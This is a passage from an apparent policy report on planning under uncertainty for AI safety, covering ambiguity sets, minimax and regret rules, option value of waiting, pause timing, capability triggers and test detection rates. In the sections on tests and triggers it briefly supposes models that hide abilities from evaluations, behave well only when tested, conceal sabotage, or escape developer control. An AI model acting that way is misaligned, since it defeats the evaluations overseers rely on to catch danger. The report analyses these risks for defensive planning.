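They tested this on a simulated retailer who pays 1 per unit to order five products and loses 100 for each unit of unmet demand, an imbalance similar to that in the release decision. The best order for a single product would cover demand about 99 percent of the time. In 85 percent of the trials, that order was larger than any demand in the 16-period record. The researchers then changed the pattern of demand after each method had placed its order. They allowed each method to cost at most 5 percentage points more than an unprotected plan under ordinary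 conditions. The table gives the median cost after the change, as a percentage above the lowest possible cost.

| Method | Demand rises for every product | Shocks become more extreme | Shocks hit new products | Shocks hit all products at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 643 | 154 | 434 | 244 |
| Kullback-Leibler set around the record | 647 | 155 | 435 | 227 |
| Wasserstein set around the record | 80 | 39 | 92 | 154 |
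| Kullback-Leibler set around a log-normal model | 52 | 52 | 47 | 31 |

The Kullback-Leibler set around the record was almost useless because it could only reweight 16 periods of mostly ordinary demand. The Wasserstein set helped much more, but it helped least when shocks hit all the products at once, because it must then move probability a long way for every product. The fitted model already gave such joint shocks some probability. Underestimating joint shocks is the kind of error a generator makes when it wrongly treats dangers as independent.

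The advantage depended on the model and on the amount of data. When Brenner and Amin replaced the log-normal model with a normal distribution, which makes extreme demand much rarer, the excess costs rose to between 49 and 229 percent. With 128 periods of data, the Wasserstein set did better than the log-normal model under three of the four changes.

In a second test, they planned power stations and transmission lines for Texas and scored the plans on 2020, an extreme year. With half a year of data, plans made using sets around a learned model cost $2.3 billion to $6.5 billion a year less than plans from a method that made recorded days worse by moving them a limited distance. With five years of data, the saving fell to between $0.07 billion and $0.76 billion a year. When the limit on distance was at its largest, the method that moved recorded days protected against electricity demand up to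 2.4 times the highest in Texas from 2001 to 2010.

In both tests, a model could learn from past records how shocks occur together. For AI, the generator may be a language model or a panel of experts, and nobody has checked how well either represents dangers that occur together. A Kullback-Leibler set around such a generator excludes any danger to which the generator assigns zero probability.

### Choosing the size of the set

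A set that is too small excludes the true distribution, while one that is too large makes the plan too cautious because it guards against absurd futures. Brenner and Amin choose the set's radius by experiment and offer no guarantee, because one cannot tell from the data how far the model is from the truth.

Other researchers learn the radius from past forecast errors. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) does this with conformal prediction. A model predicts a radius for each of many past problems. The method then calculates how much larger each radius should have been to reach the true distribution, and ranks these shortfalls from smallest to largest. To include the true distribution 95 percent of the time, it adds one of these shortfalls to the next predicted radius. If there are T past problems, it uses the shortfall whose rank is 95 percent of T +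 1, rounded up.

In 25,000 simulated problems about how much stock to order, Guo's sets contained the true distribution 95.5 percent of the time. A simpler set centred on the raw data did so only 91.1 percent of the time but led to better decisions, with an average regret of 0.68, compared with 1.22 for Guo's sets. Here, a larger radius adds the same penalty to every order, so it cannot change which order looks best. The difference in regret must therefore come from where the two sets were centred. Guo concludes that better calibration does not automatically produce better decisions.

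The guarantee also assumes that new problems resemble the old ones. In a test on investment portfolios, by an approximate measure, the sets contained the truth 94.7 percent of the time under familiar conditions. The figure fell to 76.2 percent when the conditions took values above any in the training data, and to 19.4 percent when the forecasting model had the wrong form. In a simulated sequence with an abrupt change, sets whose radius was continually adjusted in response to their errors took 123 observations to recover. A developer with ten releases a year would need about twelve years to collect that many.

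Instead of enlarging a badly centred set, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shift and reshape it. For each past case, they calculate the probability that the forecast had given to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts were right, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, outcomes have been higher than forecast, and the method moves every distribution in the set upwards. The radius that then contains the truth with probability 1 − α is

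range of outcomes × [r + √(ln(4/α) / 2m)]

where r is a bound on the error in the estimated correction and m is the number of generated scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 4.7 percent of the range. If the past cases are independent and alike, the same expression with the number of cases in place of m gives a simple value for r. Ten cases make it 47 percent of the range, so generating more scenarios does little to compensate for a short record.

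Zhou and colleagues compared their method with retraining the forecasting model on new data. After a simple shift in the average, retraining matched their method once there was enough data. When the outcomes included rare extreme values that the model could not represent, retraining left a lasting error and the reshaped sets gave lower regret. The reshaped sets also gave lower and steadier regret over most of a test on power outages in Indianapolis, including for the longest outages. So far the method works only for a single numerical outcome, such as the length of an outage.

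A radius can also change with circumstances. In a second paper, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) tested this on one portfolio of 20 American shares over two years (515 trading days), which is thin evidence. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed one, and the annual return was slightly lower, at 26.3 percent instead of 27.5 percent. Without robust protection, the same forecasts led to an annual loss of 25 percent. But the learned radius covered only 75.5 percent of forecast errors, against a target of 90 percent, because training also rewarded small radii and good returns.

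Even the simplest of these methods requires more data than an AI developer has. Guo's conformal formula gives an infinite radius at 95 percent confidence if there are fewer than 19 past problems. It also requires the true distribution in each past problem, which researchers know only in simulations. For example, if progress turns out to be fast, that single outcome is not enough to tell whether its chance was 5 or 20 percent.

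A more practical ambiguity set consists of the distributions that competent forecasters defend. If these are the two sets of probabilities in the preparation table, the worst expected cost is 7.9 for partial preparation and 7.3 for full preparation, so a developer who plans for the worst case should prepare fully. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives fast progress a 12.5 percent chance and favours partial preparation, with an expected cost of 5.95 against 6.9 for full preparation. The average is the better guide if the planner can justify giving the forecasters equal weight. Using the worst case avoids that judgement but gives the most pessimistic forecaster great influence, so the planner has to be strict about whose forecasts to include.

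### Least worst-case cost and least worst-case regret

As an ambiguity set grows, it eventually includes the distribution that puts all the probability on a plan's worst scenario. The planner then chooses the plan with the least bad worst case. Abraham Wald developed this rule, known as minimax, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), Leonard Savage proposed comparing each plan's worst regret instead. A plan's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the lowest loss any available plan would have in that scenario.

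In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided a foundation for rules between these extremes and ordinary expected cost. They proved that planners whose choices meet certain conditions act as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its worst expected result under any of them. One condition is that a planner who finds two options equally good likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one, because mixing them can offset some of the uncertainty. The theorem justifies using a set of distributions, but the set comes from the planner's own preferences, so it cannot help the planner decide which forecasts to believe.

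In the preparation table, the worst costs are 60 for no preparation, 27 for partial and 11 for full. The worst regrets are 49, 16 and 6. Full preparation is therefore the best option under both rules. The rules give different answers if its upfront cost rises from 6 to 20, which makes its total cost 20, 21 and 25 in the three scenarios.

| Preparation | Worst cost | Regret if slow | Regret if medium | Regret if fast | Worst regret |
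|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Partial | 27 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Full, at a price of 20 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 20 |

Wald's rule still chooses full preparation because its worst-case cost is 25 units, compared with 27 for partial preparation. Full preparation costs 18 units more than partial if progress is slow and 16 more if it is medium, but 2 less if it is fast. A planner minimising expected cost would choose it only if the chance of fast progress were at least 89 percent. Savage's rule chooses partial preparation. A developer who trusts the original forecast should accept a cost of up to 3.5 units for full preparation, whereas the limit is 11 under Savage's rule and 22 under Wald's.

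Wald's rule also depends heavily on the worst scenario that someone happened to list. Suppose an adviser adds a scenario in which a rival's model does 100 units of damage whatever the developer does. The plans then cost 100, 102 and 106, including the wasted preparation. Under Wald's rule, the developer would now choose no preparation, because the rule compares the plans only in their worst scenario, where preparation is useless. The choice under Savage's rule doesn't change, because the regrets in the new scenario are only 0, 2 and 6. Brenner and Amin describe a similar weakness in their own method, which selects scenarios by their cost and works badly if the costliest ones are equally costly under every plan.

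Savage's rule has a different weakness. Adding an option can change which plan the rule selects, even if the rule rejects the new option. With full preparation back at its original price of 6, suppose the developer could also expand its sales aggressively. This would earn 20 units if progress is slow but cost 30 if it is medium and 100 if it is fast. The expansion's worst regret is 89, so the rule rejects it. But the 20 units it could earn raise the other plans' regret under slow progress to 22 for partial preparation and 26 for full. The rule now selects partial preparation, although neither plan's costs have changed. If the company's board then forbids the expansion, the rule selects full preparation again.

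A defender of Savage's rule could answer that giving up a real chance to earn 20 is a loss. That justifies counting the forgone gain, but it does not explain why the gain should reverse the ranking of two plans that both forgo it. A planner who uses worst-case regret should include only options the organisation would seriously consider, and check whether removing any of them changes the answer.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

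Robust decision making is a procedure for finding and repairing a plan's weaknesses, whereas the rules so far rank plans. Analysts begin with one promising plan, a measure of performance and a threshold for failure. They simulate the plan in many futures without assigning them probabilities, then use an algorithm to find simple conditions that separate most failures from most successes. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely the remaining conditions for failure are.

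Helgeson describes a study of this kind for water supply in southern California. The analysts had 24 strategies and a model of urban demand with 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth and the cost of saving water. They started with the strategy that did best under the state's official projections and simulated it in 500 futures covering 2000 to 2030. They counted the strategy as failing in a future if another strategy would have been cheaper by more than a set amount.

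The algorithm found two groups of futures in which the strategy often failed, and it described them using only 3 of the 16 inputs. In "Soft Landing" the strategy built too much supply, and in "Rapid Growth" it built too little. Together the two groups contained 75 percent of the failures, but the strategy succeeded in almost 40 percent of the futures in each group. Analysts can describe the conditions more accurately by using more inputs, but decision makers then find the description harder to understand.

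The study defined failure by regret, so adding or removing a strategy could change which futures counted as failures, as in the example of aggressive expansion. The conditions also describe the weaknesses of the starting plan, which may make it hard to compare the alternatives fairly. Helgeson notes one reply, that analysts can repeat the process with other starting plans. Doing so gives them several descriptions of the same decision and no rule for combining them.

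The preparation example shows how the search can improve a plan. Suppose the developer starts with partial preparation and counts a total cost above 20 as failure. It is unsure what it would cost to rush its safeguards or withdraw its models, so it tests values from 10 to 60 for each. The plan fails only if progress is fast and both responses cost more than 18, so the developer needs only one response that costs 18 or less. Suppose rehearsing a withdrawal costs 1 unit now and reduces the cost of withdrawing the models to 12.

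| Preparation | Slow | Medium | Fast | Expected at 70, 25, 5% | Expected at 50, 30, 20% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 2 | 5 | 27 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 16 |
| Partial, with rehearsal | 3 | 6 | 15 | 4.35 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Full | 6 | 7 | 11 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6 |

The repaired plan's expected cost is only 0.35 higher than that of partial preparation under the first set of probabilities, and it is the lowest of any plan under the second. The repaired plan also has the lowest worst-case regret, although full preparation still has the lowest worst-case cost. If the developer lets up to ε of probability move from slow to fast progress, the repaired plan is best for any ε between about 3 and 31 percentage points, so the choice hardly depends on the exact size of the ambiguity set. Finding a better option helped more here than refining the decision rule. The repair would not help a developer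 that has published its models' weights.

### Proposals for AI governance

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes applying robust decision making to AI developers' policies for responding when a model becomes more dangerous. These policies rely on tests and triggers inside each company and treat each type of hazard separately. Mengesha argues that they have no clear response to events that cross these boundaries, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories, or a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Testing the policies against hundreds of possible futures might reveal such gaps before one of these events happens.

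Mengesha also proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do, at what point, and with what resources. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. Even organisations that disagree about a scenario's probability could discover that each is relying on another to act first. Companies have reasons to resist, since a published plan limits their freedom and they would pay for precautions that mostly benefit others.

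These are still proposals, and nobody appears to have published a completed robust decision making analysis of an AI safety policy. The main obstacle is probably the lack of a tested simulation model. Water planners know fairly well how population and rainfall affect a reservoir, but there is no tested model of how a licensing rule would affect competing AI companies, or of how an AI model's abilities lead to harm. Running an untested simulation 10,000 times does not correct its errors. If several governments and research groups adopted the same simulation, their analyses would also share those errors.

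A developer could already do a smaller analysis of one policy, such as a promise to withdraw a model within two days of discovering a serious danger. The developer could vary the assumptions about how long the danger takes to notice, how many customers depend on the model and how likely it is that someone has stolen its weights, and could measure some of these in exercises. The analysis could show which assumption the promise depends on most.

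### Probability judgements in the choice of scenarios

Some critics argue that planners should always state their probabilities and that robust methods only hide them. Someone still has to decide which scenarios to list, how wide to make each range and which distributions to admit, and these choices affect the result much as probabilities would. Helgeson's account partly supports this criticism. In the method he describes, experts set upper and lower limits for every input, and the software spreads its test cases evenly between them. Anyone who reads the share of failing cases as a measure of risk is treating all those cases as equally likely.

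In the preparation example, partial preparation fails in 71 percent of the tested futures with fast progress if the two response costs range from 10 to 60. This share, which is not the probability of failure, would have been 54 percent if the experts had set the upper limit at 40.

The best reply is that the conditions for failure do not depend on these shares. With either range, the plan fails when both responses cost more than 18, so the developer would find the same weakness and consider the same repair. Setting limits also takes less knowledge than giving a full distribution. When the developer does need a probability, to choose between the original partial and full plans, it only has to judge whether the chance of fast progress is above or below 17.5 percent (if medium progress stays at 25 percent). People with quite different forecasts may agree on that.

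The reply does not address the limits themselves. If the experts had tested costs only up to 18, the plan would never have failed, and the developer would have had no reason to rehearse a withdrawal. Leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it zero probability, an error that a Kullback-Leibler set cannot correct either. Planners who use robust methods should therefore publish their limits with a reason for each, and extend them until the plan fails, even if that means testing futures that seem far-fetched. They can then judge openly whether those futures are too unlikely to matter.

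## Acting now, waiting, or acting on a trigger

A planner who knows what conditions would make a plan fail can watch for them and act when they appear. The 1 percent threshold in the running case leaves out this option because it is based on a choice between applying safeguards today and never applying them. Waiting can lead to smaller losses, but only if the developer is likely to notice the danger in time.

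### When waiting costs less

Suppose that the forecast is a 5 percent chance of danger. Applying safeguards now costs 1. The developer could instead release the model without them and install them only if it sees signs of danger. Let q be the chance that it recognises a danger early enough to install the safeguards before any harm occurs. If the model is dangerous, the developer pays 1 with probability q and loses 100 otherwise, so waiting has an expected cost of

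0.05 × (q + 100(1 − q)) = 5 − 4.95q

This is below 1 only if q is above about 81 percent. For any other forecast, acting now is better if the probability of danger is above 1/(100 − 99q).

| Chance of recognising danger in time (q) | Act now if the forecast is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 81% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

The original threshold is the case where q is zero. A developer that has published its model's weights is close to that case.

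Planners can easily overestimate q, because someone has to notice the signs, executives have to believe them, and engineers have to finish the safeguards before the harm occurs. Even if each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, q is only 80 percent, and the developer should act now. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the developer would install needless safeguards on 10 percent of harmless models, waiting is worthwhile only if q is above 83 percent.

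### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

Waiting is most valuable before a step that can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked this out in 1974. The OECD calls this benefit of waiting quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would earn 2 units a year for two years if the model is harmless and lose 100 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 3 percent chance it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 100 = 0.88, so it is better than never publishing. But if the developer will know for certain in a year whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, so the developer should wait. Without the new information, waiting would be worth nothing, because one year's earnings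 would not justify the risk. The quasi-option value is therefore the full 1.94.

The argument depends on how the information arrives. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it comes with time, whether or not development goes ahead. If the developer could learn about the danger only by publishing, it would learn nothing by waiting a year.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck similarly argued that a company should sometimes postpone an investment that looks profitable if it could not recover the money. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) discusses how the two ideas are related. Dixit and Pindyck's version can count against precautions, since spending on safeguards may also be irreversible. In the running case, the only advantage of waiting is the chance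 of never having to pay for the safeguards.

Developers therefore have good reason to start precautions early when they can recover most of the cost by cancelling them. Suppose a developer could recover 0.8 of the 1 unit by switching the safeguards off once it learned that the model was harmless. Acting now would then have an expected cost of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, and waiting would have a lower expected cost only if q were above 96 percent.

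Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage in environmental policy, and re-examines that result for cases where damage becomes permanent past a tipping point. The result may not carry over to AI. A licensing law could be as hard to repeal as a pollution law, but an AI catastrophe could do its damage all at once, leaving no time to adjust the policy.

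A lost lead may also be irreversible. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and has less to copy as the gap closes. On these assumptions, the leader would still be ahead after a three-month pause, but could lose its lead for good if it paused for more than a year.

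### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Economists have also applied these ideas to how fast a whole society adopts AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely.

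The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as confidence grows. In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come has fallen to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

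In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also makes a disaster more damaging, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come. According to the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), the result holds only when damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left alone would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

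The example assumes that people learn at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, and that nobody can make it safer. These assumptions may not hold for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* makes the opposite assumption about learning, that regulators discover harms only through use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, especially if people can reverse it. A regulator could reconcile the two approaches by allowing early use where it is easy to reverse and delaying it elsewhere.

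*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about the harms or gain more from success. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by setting a speed limit, a cap on scale that it adjusts as information arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology. A company that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting for news, and its caution also benefits society.

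The speed limit protects the regulator when it doesn't know what the company knows or wants. But the regulator has to set the limit using its own estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, so the limit doesn't protect against a bad forecast.

### When to pause

A pause reduces risk only if people use the time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the approximate reduction in risk from each month of pause as

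mA − w

Here A is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the rest of development, m is the share of A that a month of safety research removes, and w is the risk from keeping the current model in use for that month.

Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, it carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project. At the start, the hazard ahead (A) is 1.386. A month's pause reduces it by a fraction (m) of 0.086 but adds a hazard (w) of 0.002 from the model in use, for a net reduction of 0.117, or about 8 percent. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power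 to safety, a pause remains useful until month 16.7.

Bostrom recommends a different order for many of the cases he considers: reaching advanced capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. One reason for waiting is that researchers may learn more from stronger models. Gan tested this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. It was still best to start a 12-month pause at the beginning. The best start moved to month 9.2 only when half of the early knowledge also became obsolete, and the later start lowered the risk of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. In this scenario, starting too early is only slightly worse than starting at the best time, but a pause that starts too late is harmful.

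The important unknown in both models is how quickly safety research reduces risk. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and a long wait achieves little if progress is slow. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start would reduce the risk even if safety research were only about a fiftieth as productive as assumed. But the formula includes only the risk of catastrophe, not rivals or the benefits people lose by waiting.

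A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is may also commit to limits that can't both be met. Suppose it caps the monthly risk at about 5 percent and allows at most a year of delay, which gives the developer 30 months in all. Gan calculates that safety research would have to cut the final model's risk 57-fold to meet the cap. That would take at least 17 months, even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

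### Setting a trigger

A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that sets off a prepared action. It has to come early enough to leave time for the action. Suppose a developer tests its best model every 90 days and needs 60 days to install safeguards. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger just after a test, and the safeguards are ready 150 days later. If the model's ability doubles every D days, the trigger should be no higher than

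level guarded against × 2^(−150/D)

The table uses the three doubling times that METR fitted to its time horizons. The last column is for a developer that wants safeguards in place before a model reaches an 80-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth in 150 days | Trigger as a share of the level | Trigger for 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.2-fold | 31% | 25 hours |
| 131 days | 2.2-fold | 45% | 36 hours |
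| 196 days | 1.7-fold | 59% | 47 hours |

The distance between the trigger and the level is the safety margin. A planner who does not know which growth rate is right can set the trigger for the fastest, but will then act earlier than necessary if growth turns out to be slow. Shortening the delay allows a higher trigger. Testing every 45 days instead of 90 would raise the trigger for the fastest growth rate from 31 to 44 percent of the level. Preparing the safeguards in advance, so that installing them takes 10 days, would alone raise it from 31 to 46 percent.

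Measurement error requires a wider margin. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.3 times its central estimate. To allow for an error of that size, a developer would have to divide the triggers by 2.3, lowering them to between 14 and 26 percent of the level.

Ability also grows in jumps, because it rises when a developer trains a new model. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, differ by a factor of more than two. If the trigger is set at 59 percent of the level, a jump that large could take a developer from just below the trigger to above the level in a single release. Testing every new model before anyone uses it is therefore safer than testing on a fixed schedule.

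The time horizon is only a proxy for danger. A model could become useful to a bioweapons developer without any change in its horizon. All three triggers in the last column are also above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. A better trigger would measure a step toward the harm, such as how much faster novices complete laboratory work with the model's help. Such tests take longer, so they need a wider margin.

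### When tests miss the danger

The calculation so far assumes that the first test after a model passes the trigger detects it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study what happens when tests are less reliable. They rank dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, set the danger threshold at 5, and let AI systems become more dangerous by 1 unit per time step. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of the danger. The chance that they never detect the crossing is

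exp(−R)

where R is the tests' detection rate added up over every level from the threshold to the top of the scale. The average delays below cover only the crossings that the tests detect.

| Tests | Average delay | Crossings never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| A quarter as sensitive | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
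| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 1.3 steps | 40% |

The last row has a shorter average delay than the second, but only because so many crossings go undetected. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past dangers would overlook the undetected ones.

These figures limit q in the waiting example. If the tests never detect 10 percent of crossings, q is at most 90 percent, and waiting may cost less than acting now on a 5 percent forecast. If they never detect 40 percent, q is at most 60 percent, and waiting costs at least 2, twice as much as safeguards. Bova and colleagues chose the detection rates for illustration, so the comparison shows only how much the choice between waiting and acting now depends on having tests for dangers beyond the threshold. They recommend dividing effort between such tests and tests close to the current estimate of what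 systems can do. They also assume that tests never overstate the danger, so their model omits the cost of false alarms.

Frequent testing can partly make up for weak tests. If each test has a 60 percent chance of detecting that a model has passed the trigger, a developer needs four tests to be at least 95 percent sure of detecting it. At 90-day intervals, needing four tests extends the worst-case delay from 150 to 420 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trigger would have to be set at 11 percent of the level instead of 45 percent. Testing every 30 days would cut the delay to 180 days. But this works only if the tests fail independently, and a model that hides an ability from one test may hide it from all four.

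How evaluators combine their results also affects whether they detect dangerous models in time. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who drop the hardest tasks when they run short of money. The cost of running a task doubles whenever the time a human would need for it doubles. Evaluators who tracked a weighted score of tasks solved then detected dangerous models late or not at all, while those who fitted a curve to the results, as METR does for its time horizon, had no such delay. However, the comparison favours METR's method because Bova generated the results from the same kind of curve. If real success rates follow a different pattern, extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones could also fail.

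### Separate error rates for false alarms and misses

Repeated testing creates more chances for a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of at least one. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Analysis* (1947) addresses this problem. In his method, the tester chooses an acceptable rate for each type of error beforehand, checks the evidence after every observation, and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

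Suppose a developer would accept a model that misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000, but not one that misbehaves in 1 in 100. It keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the higher rate divided by their probability at the lower rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean task multiplies it by about 0.991. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the developer follows this rule:

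apply safeguards when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

clear the model when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With α at 10 percent and β at 1 percent, the two limits are 9.9 and 0.011. A model with no failures passes after 498 tasks. The developer applies safeguards if a second failure occurs within roughly the first 250 tasks. If β, the chance of a miss, were also 10 percent, a model with no failures would pass after only 243 tasks.

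The costs of misses and false alarms can guide the choice of their rates, β and α. At a forecast of 5 percent, each percentage point of β adds 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 to the expected cost, while each point of α adds only 0.0095. Cutting the miss rate by a point therefore lowers the expected cost about five times as much as cutting the false-alarm rate by a point.

Wald's test assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the rate may rise after an update, engineers use a version that never clears the system and resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a long clean record cannot offset new failures. Neither version helps if the test tasks differ from real use or the model behaves well only when tested.

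### Planning a sequence of actions

Planners can also arrange several triggers in a sequence. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues described how in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), a paper on water management. For each action, the planner estimates the conditions under which it will stop being good enough, lists the actions that could replace it, and works out how early to start preparing them. The planner then begins with a cheap action that keeps good replacements available.

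The developer who could choose between monitoring and full safeguards already has most of such a plan. Monitoring becomes worthwhile at a 0.29 percent chance of danger, and full safeguards become the better choice at 2.7 percent. If the chance doubles every 131 days as models improve, and the developer again needs 150 days to notice and respond, it should start building the full safeguards when the chance reaches about 1.2 percent. It should also avoid making them useless in the meantime. Publishing the weights, for example, would end the monitoring and rule out the later steps.

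This kind of plan works only if a signal appears before the harm. Sea levels rise slowly enough for water planners to measure the change and respond. A model that conceals a tendency to sabotage its users' work may give no measurable sign until it acts. If so, q is close to zero and the original 1 percent threshold applies.

### Should triggers be binding?

A binding trigger obliges the developer to act even if its managers would then prefer not to. The main argument for one is that people reinterpret bad news. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. Developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially near a deadline, and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. This is harder if they fixed the test, the threshold and the response in advance.

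The main argument against binding triggers is that managers may know something the trigger does not measure. Suppose that models that set off the trigger have an average 5 percent chance of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and that applying a binding rule causes a loss of 1 per model. If managers exempt half of these models for reasons unrelated to risk, the average loss rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If they can pick out the safer half, and only 0.2 percent of those are dangerous, the average loss falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Discretion therefore helps only if the exempted models have an average risk below the 1 percent threshold. Managers under pressure to release a model are poorly placed to judge that, so it makes sense for someone who does not profit from the release to grant exemptions.

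A trigger may also be set at the wrong level. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent when the test tasks changed, and that change alone could have set off a trigger stated in hours. A binding rule should therefore specify the version of the test and how to convert the trigger if the test changes. It can also set a date for reviewing the trigger, preferably when no release is pending, so that nobody has to argue about the number and a particular model at the same time.

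Competition is harder to deal with, because a developer has the strongest reason to abandon a trigger if rivals are catching up when it goes off. Sticking to the trigger may not make the world safer either. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the total risk if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader most in the last months, when capabilities are highest, letting the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Requiring the leader to always reserve some computing power for safety and customers spreads the delay more evenly.

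An agreement that binds both countries avoids this problem as long as each has time to respond if the other cheats. Gan calculates that this time shrinks during a pause because both sides keep adding computing power, which would let a secret project advance faster. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 over the first two years of the pause. The countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. These dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs. But if the response time does shrink, countries that agree to a pause would have to increase monitoring during the pause or limit the growth of computing power as well.

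## What AI developers and governments have done with uncertain forecasts

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as triggers. These are levels of ability at which a company has said stronger measures apply. Several times since May 2025, companies have had to act before they could tell whether a model had crossed one. Their own documents record much of what they knew and did.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

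Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a capability threshold that a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

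A risk threshold, such as the 1 percent in the running case, instead limits the probability of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds a more principled basis for decisions than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but they think nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help decide where the capability thresholds should be, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

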